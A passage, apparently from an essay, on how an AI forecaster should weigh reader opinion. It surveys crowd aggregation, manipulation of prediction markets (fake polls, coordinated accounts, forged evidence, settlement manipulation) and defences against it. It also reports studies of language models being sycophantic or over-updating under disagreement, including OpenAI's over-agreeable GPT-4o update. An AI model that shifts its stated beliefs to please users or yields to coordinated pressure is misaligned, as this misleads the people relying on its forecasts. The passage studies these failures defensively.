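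Seeing the human median forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28%. After rounding, GPT-4's average Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15 (lower is better). Both models revised their forecasts more when they started further from the median. The models wrote out their reasons for trusting or distrusting the crowd on each question, but simply averaging their first forecasts with the human median worked slightly better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

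The evidence for that difference is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 suggest. The test treated the three runs on each question as separate observations, although all three had the same outcome and the same human median. The study also covered only 31 questions.

The success of plain averaging also doesn't mean that an AI forecaster today should give its readers half the weight. The people in the tournament were practised forecasters competing on accuracy. They could also follow the news, while the models worked mainly from a background text, so the human median probably added facts as well as judgment. A current system that searches the web already has most of those facts, and its *s*₁ is smaller. The study supports setting the weight in advance from past scores, particularly since language models can give other people's opinions too much weight.

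### Choosing whose opinions count

The operator can make the crowd more accurate by selecting its members. In the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament, adding bots to a team helped only while the added bots were good. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the team of the ten best, and Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten.

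Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, used simulations and 90 existing data sets to test a method that ranks judges by a few recent results and averages the estimates of the top five. The method was accurate in a wide range of conditions. Averaging everyone does badly when a few people are much better informed than the rest, and following the single best person does badly when past results are a poor guide. Averaging the top five offers some protection against both problems.

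A person's effect on the crowd's accuracy matters as well as their own past accuracy. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared the crowd's score with and without each person, then kept only the people who had improved it. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, this worked better than weighting everyone equally or weighting them by their own accuracy. A slightly less accurate person who makes different mistakes can improve the group more than someone with an excellent score who repeats the consensus.

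Short track records are misleading when there are many people to choose from. If 1,000 readers guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 11 of them will get at least nine right. The operator should therefore use one set of questions to select people and another to measure the group's accuracy.

The forecaster should also select these readers before asking them about the bill. Selecting them for past accuracy doesn't favour either answer, but it could if the forecaster had already seen their numbers. The selected readers must still answer before they see the forecast. If their median proves as accurate as the forecaster, it deserves half the weight, compared with the 14% the forecaster gives a random sample.

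The operator has no forecasting score for an anonymous reader with no history. It could invite the reader to register under a pseudonym and build a record, which would let good forecasters gain influence without revealing who they are.

### When the forecaster has a known bias

The formula for the best weight assumes that the forecaster is as likely to be too high as too low. That may not be true on some subjects, and critics who keep saying "too low" may then deserve far more weight. AI progress is the most prominent example. The forecasters Alexander cites had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an AI-generated proof that the equations describing the motion of fluids can break down in finite time, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The 5% forecast gets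 a Brier score of 0.90.

One such miss is weak evidence of bias, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. OpenAI set its agents to work on all six open problems on 1 September, using a model that had been in training only since late August. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A reader who objected to the 5% estimate in June couldn't have known about that model, but could have pointed to a long list of earlier forecasts that had been too low.

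Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open mathematical problem. Todd, a writer on AI who had expected faster progress than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

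Forecasts by people close to the field also dated quickly. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined the AI evaluator METR, predicted how long a software task the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, up from about five hours for the best model at the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that less than two months later a new model had an estimated limit of about 12 hours. That estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

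Suppose a bias of this kind makes the forecaster's log odds too low by 1 on average, on top of its typical error of 0.6. Its mean squared error is then 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. If the critics have no bias and the other figures stay the same, the best weight to give them rises from 0.14 to 0.67.

Removing the bias itself would be better. If the forecaster adds 1 to its log odds on such questions, a forecast of 5% becomes 12.5%, and the critics' weight returns to 0.14. The correction would have improved the Brier score on the Millennium Problem only from 0.90 to 0.77, because an unlikely event remains unlikely after adjusting for the forecaster's usual excess of caution.

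The size of the correction is hard to estimate because the misses aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and that forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the old one. When the fast trend continued, forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low, so those misses are closer to one surprise than to three. Alexander reports that some experts see no problem with forecasts of AI progress. The repeated underestimates over several years make that hard to accept, though the number of separate failures is small.

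Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, described a very rapid path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. An operator that raised every AI forecast because of the record in mathematics would make some forecasts in other areas less accurate.

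The wording of a question can also decide whether a forecast was too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes a question from its panel on AI, which asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Problem. Requiring that somebody win the prize money would set a much higher bar. By early December AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the problems, but Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had received an award for them.

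Giving more weight to the public wouldn't have fixed the superforecasters' predictions of AI progress, because in Todd's comparison the public underestimated it about as badly. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster could have done well by assuming that whatever those leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to eighteen months. But the leaders have products to sell, and it is easy to pick the most accurate group in hindsight, so an operator should test such a rule on new questions before relying on it.

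A critic who writes "you always underestimate AI" is making a claim about the forecaster's record, and the forecaster should check it against settled questions of the same type. Once it has corrected for any bias it finds, further replies with the same criticism give it no reason to revise its confidence again.

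## Limiting organised manipulation

The forecaster gives the blind sample a weight of 0.14, based on how useful similar samples of readers were on past questions. Those readers had no particular reason to mislead anyone. Once people rely on a forecast, someone may gain by moving it, so the past accuracy of honest readers becomes a poor guide to how useful the replies are.

### Who gains from moving a forecast

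Traders have the most direct motive. If a prediction market tends to follow the AI forecaster, someone who holds contracts on the bill passing can sell them at a profit as soon as the published probability rises, even if the bill later fails. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters and donors now treat market odds as a sign of how a candidate is doing, which gives campaigns a motive too. Wealthy partisans could bid up their candidate's odds in the hope that the other side's supporters stay at home, according to Fortune (2026), and candidates could use good odds to raise money or win endorsements. A favourable forecast from a respected AI system would serve these purposes just as well. A company waiting for a regulator's approval would also like investors to see a high probability of getting it.

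Other people only want reassurance, and keep objecting until the forecast reassures them. They have no plan and no financial motive, but a forecaster that yields a little to each objection will end up just as wrong as if they had manipulated it deliberately.

Manipulators can open many accounts, coordinate replies to look independent, plant false evidence, or repeat a demand until someone gives in. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes a campaign that used several of these methods. Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported on 10 March that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on the prediction market Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. Over the next few days, people using different names and platforms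 asked about the report or pressed Fabian to say that Israel had intercepted the missile. A fabricated screenshot showed Fabian agreeing to the change. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Another sent threats with deadlines and spoke of losing $900,000, but Fabian did not change the report.

Fabian had found it odd that two strangers asked about the same trivial detail within a day. An operator could watch for the same sign. Such pressure could also mislead an AI forecaster that relies on news reports, even if nobody replied to the forecast.

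### Why claims from interested parties carry little information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener but wants a different result.

In a simple version, an insider knows the right probability for the bill, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The insider wants the published number to be 10 points too high, and the forecaster knows this. If the forecaster believed any exact number, the insider would add 10 points to the truth, so exact numbers aren't credible, but a vaguer message can be. For example, the insider might say only whether the right probability is below or above 30%, and the forecaster would then publish the middle of that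 range, 15% or 65%. If the right number is 29%, the insider would like to see 39%, which is 24 points from 15% and 26 points from 65%, so the insider truthfully says "below". If the right number is 31%, the insider would like to see 41%, which is closer to 65%, so the insider truthfully says "above". The insider has no reason to lie, but the forecaster learns only which side of 30% the right probability is on.

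The dividing line is at 50% minus twice the bias. With a bias of 2 points, the insider could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. With a bias of 25 points, the line reaches zero and no message is credible. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing, and cheap talk conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed. It also conveys nothing, however many messages arrive, if a campaign wants the highest possible forecast whatever the truth, because the campaign would always send whichever message raised the number most.

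*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Checkable evidence, such as the committee's vote on the bill, belongs in the second category. Once the forecaster has confirmed the vote, it has the same likelihood ratio whether a lobbyist or a neutral reader posted the link. Interested parties may be the most useful readers, since they have the strongest reason to look for facts. Their silence can also be informative. If the bill's sponsors would certainly publicise a promise of support from the finance minister, not having announced one suggests that they don't have one.

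### How far manipulation moves prediction markets

Most of the evidence on how well manipulation works comes from prediction markets. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that it may make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target that other traders don't know exactly. Those traders correct for the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The part of the push they can't predict creates mispriced contracts, which makes it more profitable to be well informed. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that an extra purchase raises the price if everyone else's trades stay the same, but traders who expect manipulation will change theirs.

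A comment thread lacks this protection, because nobody earns anything by correcting a fake reply.

Early experiments mostly supported the optimistic view that markets resist manipulation. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes one in which Camerer placed large racetrack bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a reason to mislead outsiders who could see only the prices. The traders tried, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate. In other laboratory markets, manipulators did succeed when they had plenty of money and no aim other than manipulation.

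Rasooly and Rozzi then ran a much larger field experiment. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users traded mainly for charity donations and prestige, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or left it alone. The resulting 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets had closed by 25% after a week, by 31% after 30 days, and by about 41% after 60 days in the markets that were still open. A follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency convertible to dollars gave broadly similar results. Its trades cost an average of $15.72 each.

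These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, where 33% of the gap closed in a week, compared with 17% in those with fewer. They also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus carried the same question (47% compared with 23%), although that difference was only marginally significant. In the researchers' model, recovery is slower when traders have no other estimate, because they treat the price as information and partly adopt the manipulator's number. If everyone relied on the price completely, it would never recover. An AI forecaster could therefore make a false price last longer if it follows the market and the market's traders read its forecasts.

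Larger markets cost more to move. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated that a typical five-point move on Polymarket in 2024 and 2025 was associated with about $22,000 of net buying or selling, among contracts where they could detect an effect. They also measured how often news articles quoted a market's odds within a week of a large move. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move was associated with about $5,000 of net trading, and journalists quoted the odds 0.55% of the time. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were $57,000 and 6.9%. Dividing the dollar amount by the citation rate gives $0.7–1.0 million per expected citation at every level of prominence. The calculation doesn't show that anyone manipulated these markets, and a manipulator could recover part of the money by selling the contracts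 later.

Journalists ignore obscure prediction markets, which protects their readers from being misled by them. An AI forecaster may read any market that matches its question, so misleading it could cost closer to $5,000 than $1 million.

A big trade isn't necessarily manipulation. In 2024 a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Trump won, so the trader may simply have wanted to make money.

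False evidence can move a prediction market's price without any large bet. In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies published invented polls, one of which put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead in her re-election campaign. Her campaign shared it. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a Bass victory on the prediction market Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. According to The American Prospect, the price on Polymarket rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 cents before the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax, though other news may have contributed. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the 21-year-old man responsible called it a social experiment and denied seeking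 a profit.

Manipulators can sometimes change the outcome itself. Polymarket offered a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found bursts of Bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds, after which the price partly reversed. When a burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% normally. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators from their profits, which came to $8.2 million in the affected windows. Hanson and Oprea's informed traders couldn't help here, because the false price determined the payout before anyone could correct it.

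In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and the manipulation largely disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch made $8,000 in the 79 days after. An AI forecaster can similarly use a market's average price over a day or more instead of the latest trade. This would filter out brief spikes, but not distortions that last for weeks, as they did on Manifold.

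### Summaries that resist fake answers

Suppose 20% of the accounts in the operator's sample are fake and all of them answer 99%. Out of every 100 answers, 80 are honest. The median is the 50th answer from the bottom, which is the 50th of the 80 honest ones, or their 62.5th percentile. Making the fake answers more extreme wouldn't move it further. If 40% of answers were fake, the median would be at the honest respondents' 83rd percentile, and above 50% the fake accounts would control it completely.

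The effect in percentage points depends on how much honest readers disagree. If their private views are spread evenly over 30, 45, 60, 75 and 91%, as in the earlier table, the median rises from 60% to 75%. With a weight of 0.14, that raises the bill's forecast from 48% to 50%.

A plain average would have risen only to 68%, since no answer can exceed 100%. The median's advantage is clearer when the operator averages log odds, which have no upper limit. If the fake accounts answered 99.99%, that average would rise from about 64% to 91%.

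A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of answers at each end and averages the rest. Dropping 20% at each end would remove all the fakes, but also the 20 lowest honest answers, and the remaining answers would average 69%. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) shows that a method of this kind is the best possible for combining experts' decisions under one measure of error, but leaves combining probabilities to future work.

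Both methods can discard good information. If ten readers in a hundred know that the finance minister will block the bill and answer 5%, the median will barely move. Neither method catches a careful attacker, because fake answers of 75% would move the median as far as answers of 99% and would look ordinary.

### Letting people earn influence

Past accuracy helps identify attackers whose answers look ordinary. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested this with groups of ten AI agents, some of which deliberately reported low probabilities so that the group would miss real cases. With no attackers, the median missed 12% of real cases, and a method that weighted agents by their past contribution missed 9%. With three attackers, the median missed 28% and the weighted method 18%. With five, the median missed 93% and the weighted method 65%, so weighting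 by past contribution also fails once attackers make up half the group.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proposes a stricter rule for sites that recommend films or articles. The system records how much each person's ratings have improved or worsened its predictions. It limits the person's influence so that the harm they could do next never exceeds the good they have done so far plus a small starting allowance. An operator who can tolerate a total harm of *c* from an attacker with *n* accounts sets the allowance at *c*/*n*.

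An AI forecaster could measure harm by the Brier score. If the operator tolerates a total harm of 0.1 and plans for 1,000 fake accounts, each new account can worsen the forecasts by at most 0.0001 in total. A reader whose answers have improved the forecasts by 0.02 could do up to 0.0201 of harm. Attackers can raise their limit by answering honestly, but they must first help the forecaster about as much as they later harm it. They might still raise their limit by answering questions about football matches, then use it to distort the forecast for a bill that matters far more, so the operator should keep separate records for different subjects.

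Resnick and Sami prove that any system with this protection must ignore some of what genuine new users know, because it takes many answers to tell an informed person from a random guesser. They also prove that a secure system has to ignore everyone if an attacker can create unlimited accounts.

The operator therefore needs to limit each person to one account, for example by checking identity documents. Such checks will deter some of the best-informed readers, including officials who could lose their jobs for commenting. The operator could reduce that risk by letting a separate organisation check identities and pass on only a pseudonym. Verification doesn't prevent real people from selling their votes. Resnick and Sami mention a market in which people paid users of the news site Digg to promote articles.

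A campaign could also ask thousands of genuine supporters to reply. They can't volunteer for a random sample, but they could sign up as readers and wait for an invitation. The operator can prevent this by inviting only people who had accounts before it announced the question.

### Capping movement and confirming facts

A cap on how far opinion without new evidence can move the forecast limits the damage if the other defences fail. The blind sample moved the bill's forecast by only 0.08 log odds, from 46% to 48%. If manipulators forced the crowd's number to 99%, the same weight (0.143 before rounding) would move the forecast from 46% to 63%. If the operator set the cap at 0.2 log odds, the forecast would rise only to 51%.

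With these figures, the cap takes effect only when the crowd's number is above about 78%. An honest crowd may sometimes be that confident. If it said 90%, the weighting formula would give 54% and the cap would hold the forecast at 51%. Assuming 54% was right, the cap would worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.001. In the attack, assuming 48% was right, the cap improves the expected score by about 0.02. The cap is therefore worth having if more than about 5% of the cases in which it takes effect are attacks.

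The operator must measure the cap from the evidence-only forecast. If the operator used the latest published forecast instead, each wave of complaints could raise the forecast by 0.2 in log-odds, and five waves would take it from 46% to 70%. A fixed starting point also protects the forecast from repeated requests for reassurance, which is especially important if training on user approval has made the model too agreeable.

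Confirmed evidence is exempt from the cap, which gives manipulators a reason to forge some. Suppose a reader posts a letter in which the finance minister drops her opposition to the bill. Genuine letters like this would appear in 20% of cases where such a bill becomes law and 5% of cases where it fails, a likelihood ratio of 4. If none were forged, the letter would raise the forecast from 46% to 77%. But if forgeries appear in a further 10% of cases whatever happens to the bill, the ratio falls to 0.30/0.15 = 2 and the forecast should rise to 63%. If they appear in a further 50% of cases, the ratio is 1.27 and the forecast should rise to 52%. A forecaster known to act on unconfirmed letters will attract more forgeries, so it should ask the ministry whether the letter is genuine before making a large change.

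A simple check worked against the fake polls. The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne noticed that Median Strategies had left out basic information about its methods. They asked for more, received no answer and kept the polls out of their databases. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne conceded that the hoaxer could have invented plausible answers, so confirmation should come from someone the original source doesn't control. Waiting for confirmation can delay a correct revision. If the minister's letter is genuine, the forecast will be too low until the ministry replies.

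### Newcomers and minorities who are right

Critics could object that these defences favour established readers and conventional opinions. A newcomer has little weight, a small minority barely moves the median, and the cap limits everyone who can't supply new evidence. Some of the people who lose influence will be right, and Resnick and Sami's proof means a better design can't avoid this entirely.

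However, the limits apply only to bare disagreement. If a reader who joined this morning is the first to link to the committee's vote, the forecast still rises from 30% to 46%. A newcomer who finds a mistake in the base rate can change the forecast just as much. The limits mainly hurt people who know something they can't show, such as an official who has heard privately that the minister will give way. The forecaster can treat what they say as a lead to investigate. The operator can also score newcomers' answers from the first day, before those answers count, so that good forecasters don't wait longer than necessary to have influence.

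The operator can also look for minority opinions that the median would hide. If a tenth of the sample answers 5% while most people answer about 60%, the operator should ask the smaller group for reasons and have the forecaster search for evidence that supports their answer. An unusual opinion can then prompt an investigation without changing the forecast by itself. Manipulators could trigger needless searches, but these do far less harm than a false forecast.

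*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a reputation system whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. The system helps users decide whom to deal with, so different groups can make different choices. But a forecaster has to publish one probability for the bill, and it can't satisfy both a group that says 5% and one that says 60%. It can show both numbers next to its own and keep each group's track record for the next question.

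## How language models react to disagreement and what corrects them

The weight of 0.14 and the cap of 0.2 log odds limit the influence of opinion on the bill's forecast only if opinion enters through the formula alone. But the AI forecaster is a language model that also reads the replies. If it reads 350 demands for a higher number while checking the committee report, its own estimate may rise above 46% before the operator applies the weight or cap. Experiments that challenge models' answers suggest that this effect can be large, and they also show that the same model can revise its answers too little.

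### Stubborn and easily swayed at once

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) questioned models in two turns. In the first, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. In the second, they gave it advice from a made-up adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% (no better than guessing) and 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it, or was blank.

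They also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, who would remember answering, a language model has no record of its first answer except the text it is given.

The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its original answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice opposed its original answer, it changed in 39.2% of cases with that answer visible and in 85.0% with it hidden. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave the model no new information.

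The model also reacted too strongly to opposition. In the experiment, when it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The likelihood ratio is 7 to 3 against the model's answer, so its confidence should fall to 63%. If it moved 2.58 times as far, its confidence would fall to 37% and it would switch answers.

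This imbalance breaks the martingale property. A model that is 80% confident should expect the adviser to agree 62% of the time, and correct updates would then average to zero. With the measured ratios, the model would lose 9 to 10 points of confidence on average just by asking for advice.

A Bayesian would switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence. With an adviser who was right 50% of the time, and whose advice therefore carried no information, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. Gemma quickly became resistant to switching as its confidence rose above each threshold.

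A model can be both stubborn and too easily swayed, because the two tendencies have different causes, and one can hide the other. When the model saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was about 9 points too high, because seeing its answer raised its confidence more than overreacting to the advice lowered it. After subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that the advice still had twice the effect it should have had. A forecaster that can see its published forecast of 30% might therefore resist the first objections and still give each of them too much weight.

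The boost appeared only when Gemma was shown the answer as its own. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when they hid it (31.3%). Gemma also wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, because when the researchers planted a wrong answer as its own in an easy task about even numbers, it changed that answer in 74.5% of cases.

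GPT-4o also stuck to answers it could see and overreacted to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers could not test whether it overreacted because they had no access to the probabilities they needed. These models are now old, and advice is easier to weigh when the adviser's accuracy is stated than when it comes from a stranger in a comment thread.

### Deference to users and to other sources

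Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of sycophancy comes from a general habit of revising answers in response to whatever the prompt contains, rather than from a wish to please the user. They tested two recent models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it.

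The models often accepted a false claim regardless of who made it. They followed users more often than neutral third parties, and experts, reference works and lookup tools more often still. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

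The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user, by telling a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, although training on people's approval could still have created a habit of deferring to users.

The most worrying result for an AI forecaster is that most models shifted nearly as much when a user merely reported a lookup tool's answer as when the tool itself returned it. A reader who writes "the parliament's website now lists the bill as passed" might sway the forecaster almost as much as the website would, so the forecaster has to open the page and check.

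Models that yield less to users also tend to accept fewer corrections. Shapira and colleagues compared the models on questions where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from credible sources, the rates were 27% and 98%.

Opus 5 resisted users much more than Sonnet 5 did, but it adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources. Half the suggestions were right, so it accepted at most 54% of the correct ones from those sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of users' wrong suggestions and 96% of the wrong ones from credible sources. Its adoption rate was 20 points higher for credible sources than for users, compared with 6 points for Opus 5. Neither model had both the large gap and the low adoption rate for bare disagreement that an AI forecaster needs.

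### Measuring sycophancy in probabilities

A forecaster can be sycophantic by moving from 30% to 40%, even though it still considers the outcome unlikely. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure such shifts in log odds. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person who believes the outcome will happen, and with a user who writes "I believe" it will. The difference between the last two probabilities, in log odds, is the extra effect of the opinion being the user's.

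When the researchers asked directly for a probability, a user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log odds by an average of 0.40, enough to turn 30% into 39%. A third person's opinion raised them by 0.32, so only 0.08 was specific to the user. A user's opinion raised Claude Haiku 4.5's log odds by 0.15, enough to turn 30% into 33%, and about half of that was specific to the user. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, moved by 1.16, enough to turn 30% into 58%, and a third person's opinion hardly affected it.

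Subtracting the third person's effect avoids counting every response to an opinion as sycophancy, but it assumes that the model's response to a third person is reasonable, whatever its size. If a third person's unexplained belief is almost no evidence, most of GPT-4o mini's shift of 0.40 is an error, yet this method counts only a fifth of the shift as sycophancy.

BASIL's second measure checks the model against its own stated beliefs. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is before it sees a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should report after seeing the evidence. A user's opinion usually increased the error when models had moved too far on the evidence, and usually reduced it when they had moved too little, because the opinion happened to push them the right way.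 An operator who looked only at the average error could therefore mistake sycophancy for good judgment.

A model can also keep its stated probability fixed while its wording makes the claim sound more or less likely. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had other models read each prompt and response and estimate how probable the writer of each seemed to think a claim was. They tested 18 models on 349 claims, using prompts that expressed belief or doubt but offered no new evidence. The score is 100 times the slope of the response's log odds on the user's, so a score of 20 means that the response's log odds move a fifth as far as the user's.

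Among the leading models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Suppose one reader thinks the bill has an 80% chance and another thinks 20%. If a model with a score of 28 gave answers centred on 30%, its answers would suggest 39% to the first reader and 23% to the second.

Scores rose for every model when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 went from about zero to 19, and the highest score among the leading models was 70. The researchers counted only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered, so the models should have questioned the assumption. An operator should be careful with an instruction such as "update the forecast to reflect the public's concerns", because it assumes the concerns justify an update.

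### Tests on forecasts

Most of these experiments use factual questions, so their results may not apply to forecasts. A model can often recognise the right latitude or historical date when someone suggests it, but it can't recognise the right answer to whether a bill will pass in June. The right response to an objection is also often to change a forecast by a few percentage points, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong wouldn't measure.

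Some studies use future events or something close to them. In one of BASIL's three tasks, the model predicts how an unfinished conversation will end, for example whether two negotiators will reach a deal. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) gave four open models 800 questions of this kind and added users' suggestions. When all the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. When all were right, it rose by 18 to 42 points. Interpolating between these figures implies that suggestions helped only if more than about 48 to 59% of them were right.

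The models in that study did better or worse depending on how good the suggestions were. If an AI forecaster reacted to readers in the same way, the quality of its forecasts would depend on who chose to reply.

Other studies tested how models respond to people's forecasts when no one is objecting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models stay close to market prices when the prompt includes them. Several were more cautious than the market at the extremes, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout, which rarely gave probabilities near 100% even when the market did. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the models they tested also moved toward the median human forecast when shown it.

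These studies support the finding that outside opinions change models' answers, sometimes a great deal, but none tested a model's response to hundreds of public objections to a probability it had already published. How far a current AI forecaster would revise its probability under such pressure is still unknown.

### Why readers' approval is a poor training signal

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in early trials seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour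 was slightly off.

User approval is an unreliable signal of accuracy because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which both human raters and models trained on their preferences gave higher scores to responses that affirmed the user. Training on those scores rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

The problem is worse for forecasts because readers rate them long before anyone knows the outcome. Most people who reply about the bill want a number near 80%. If the evidence justifies 48%, publishing 80% would please them and worsen the expected Brier score by 0.32², or about 0.10. An operator can use ratings to learn whether an explanation was clear, but should train the probabilities on outcomes.

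Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should express calibrated uncertainty and give honest opinions even when people would rather hear something else, so a reader's insistence on 80% would not justify publishing that figure. OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganised in October 2026, starts from faithfulness to human intent and also lists honesty and transparency among its five values. A model following it would have to work out what the reader wants. That is presumably an accurate forecast, so giving in would fail the reader as well as being dishonest.

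Neither set of principles specifies how many points a forecaster should change its confidence in response to an objection. A developer's principles don't guarantee that its models will follow them, as Claude Fable 5's score of 19 on instructions shows.

### Training models to resist and accept

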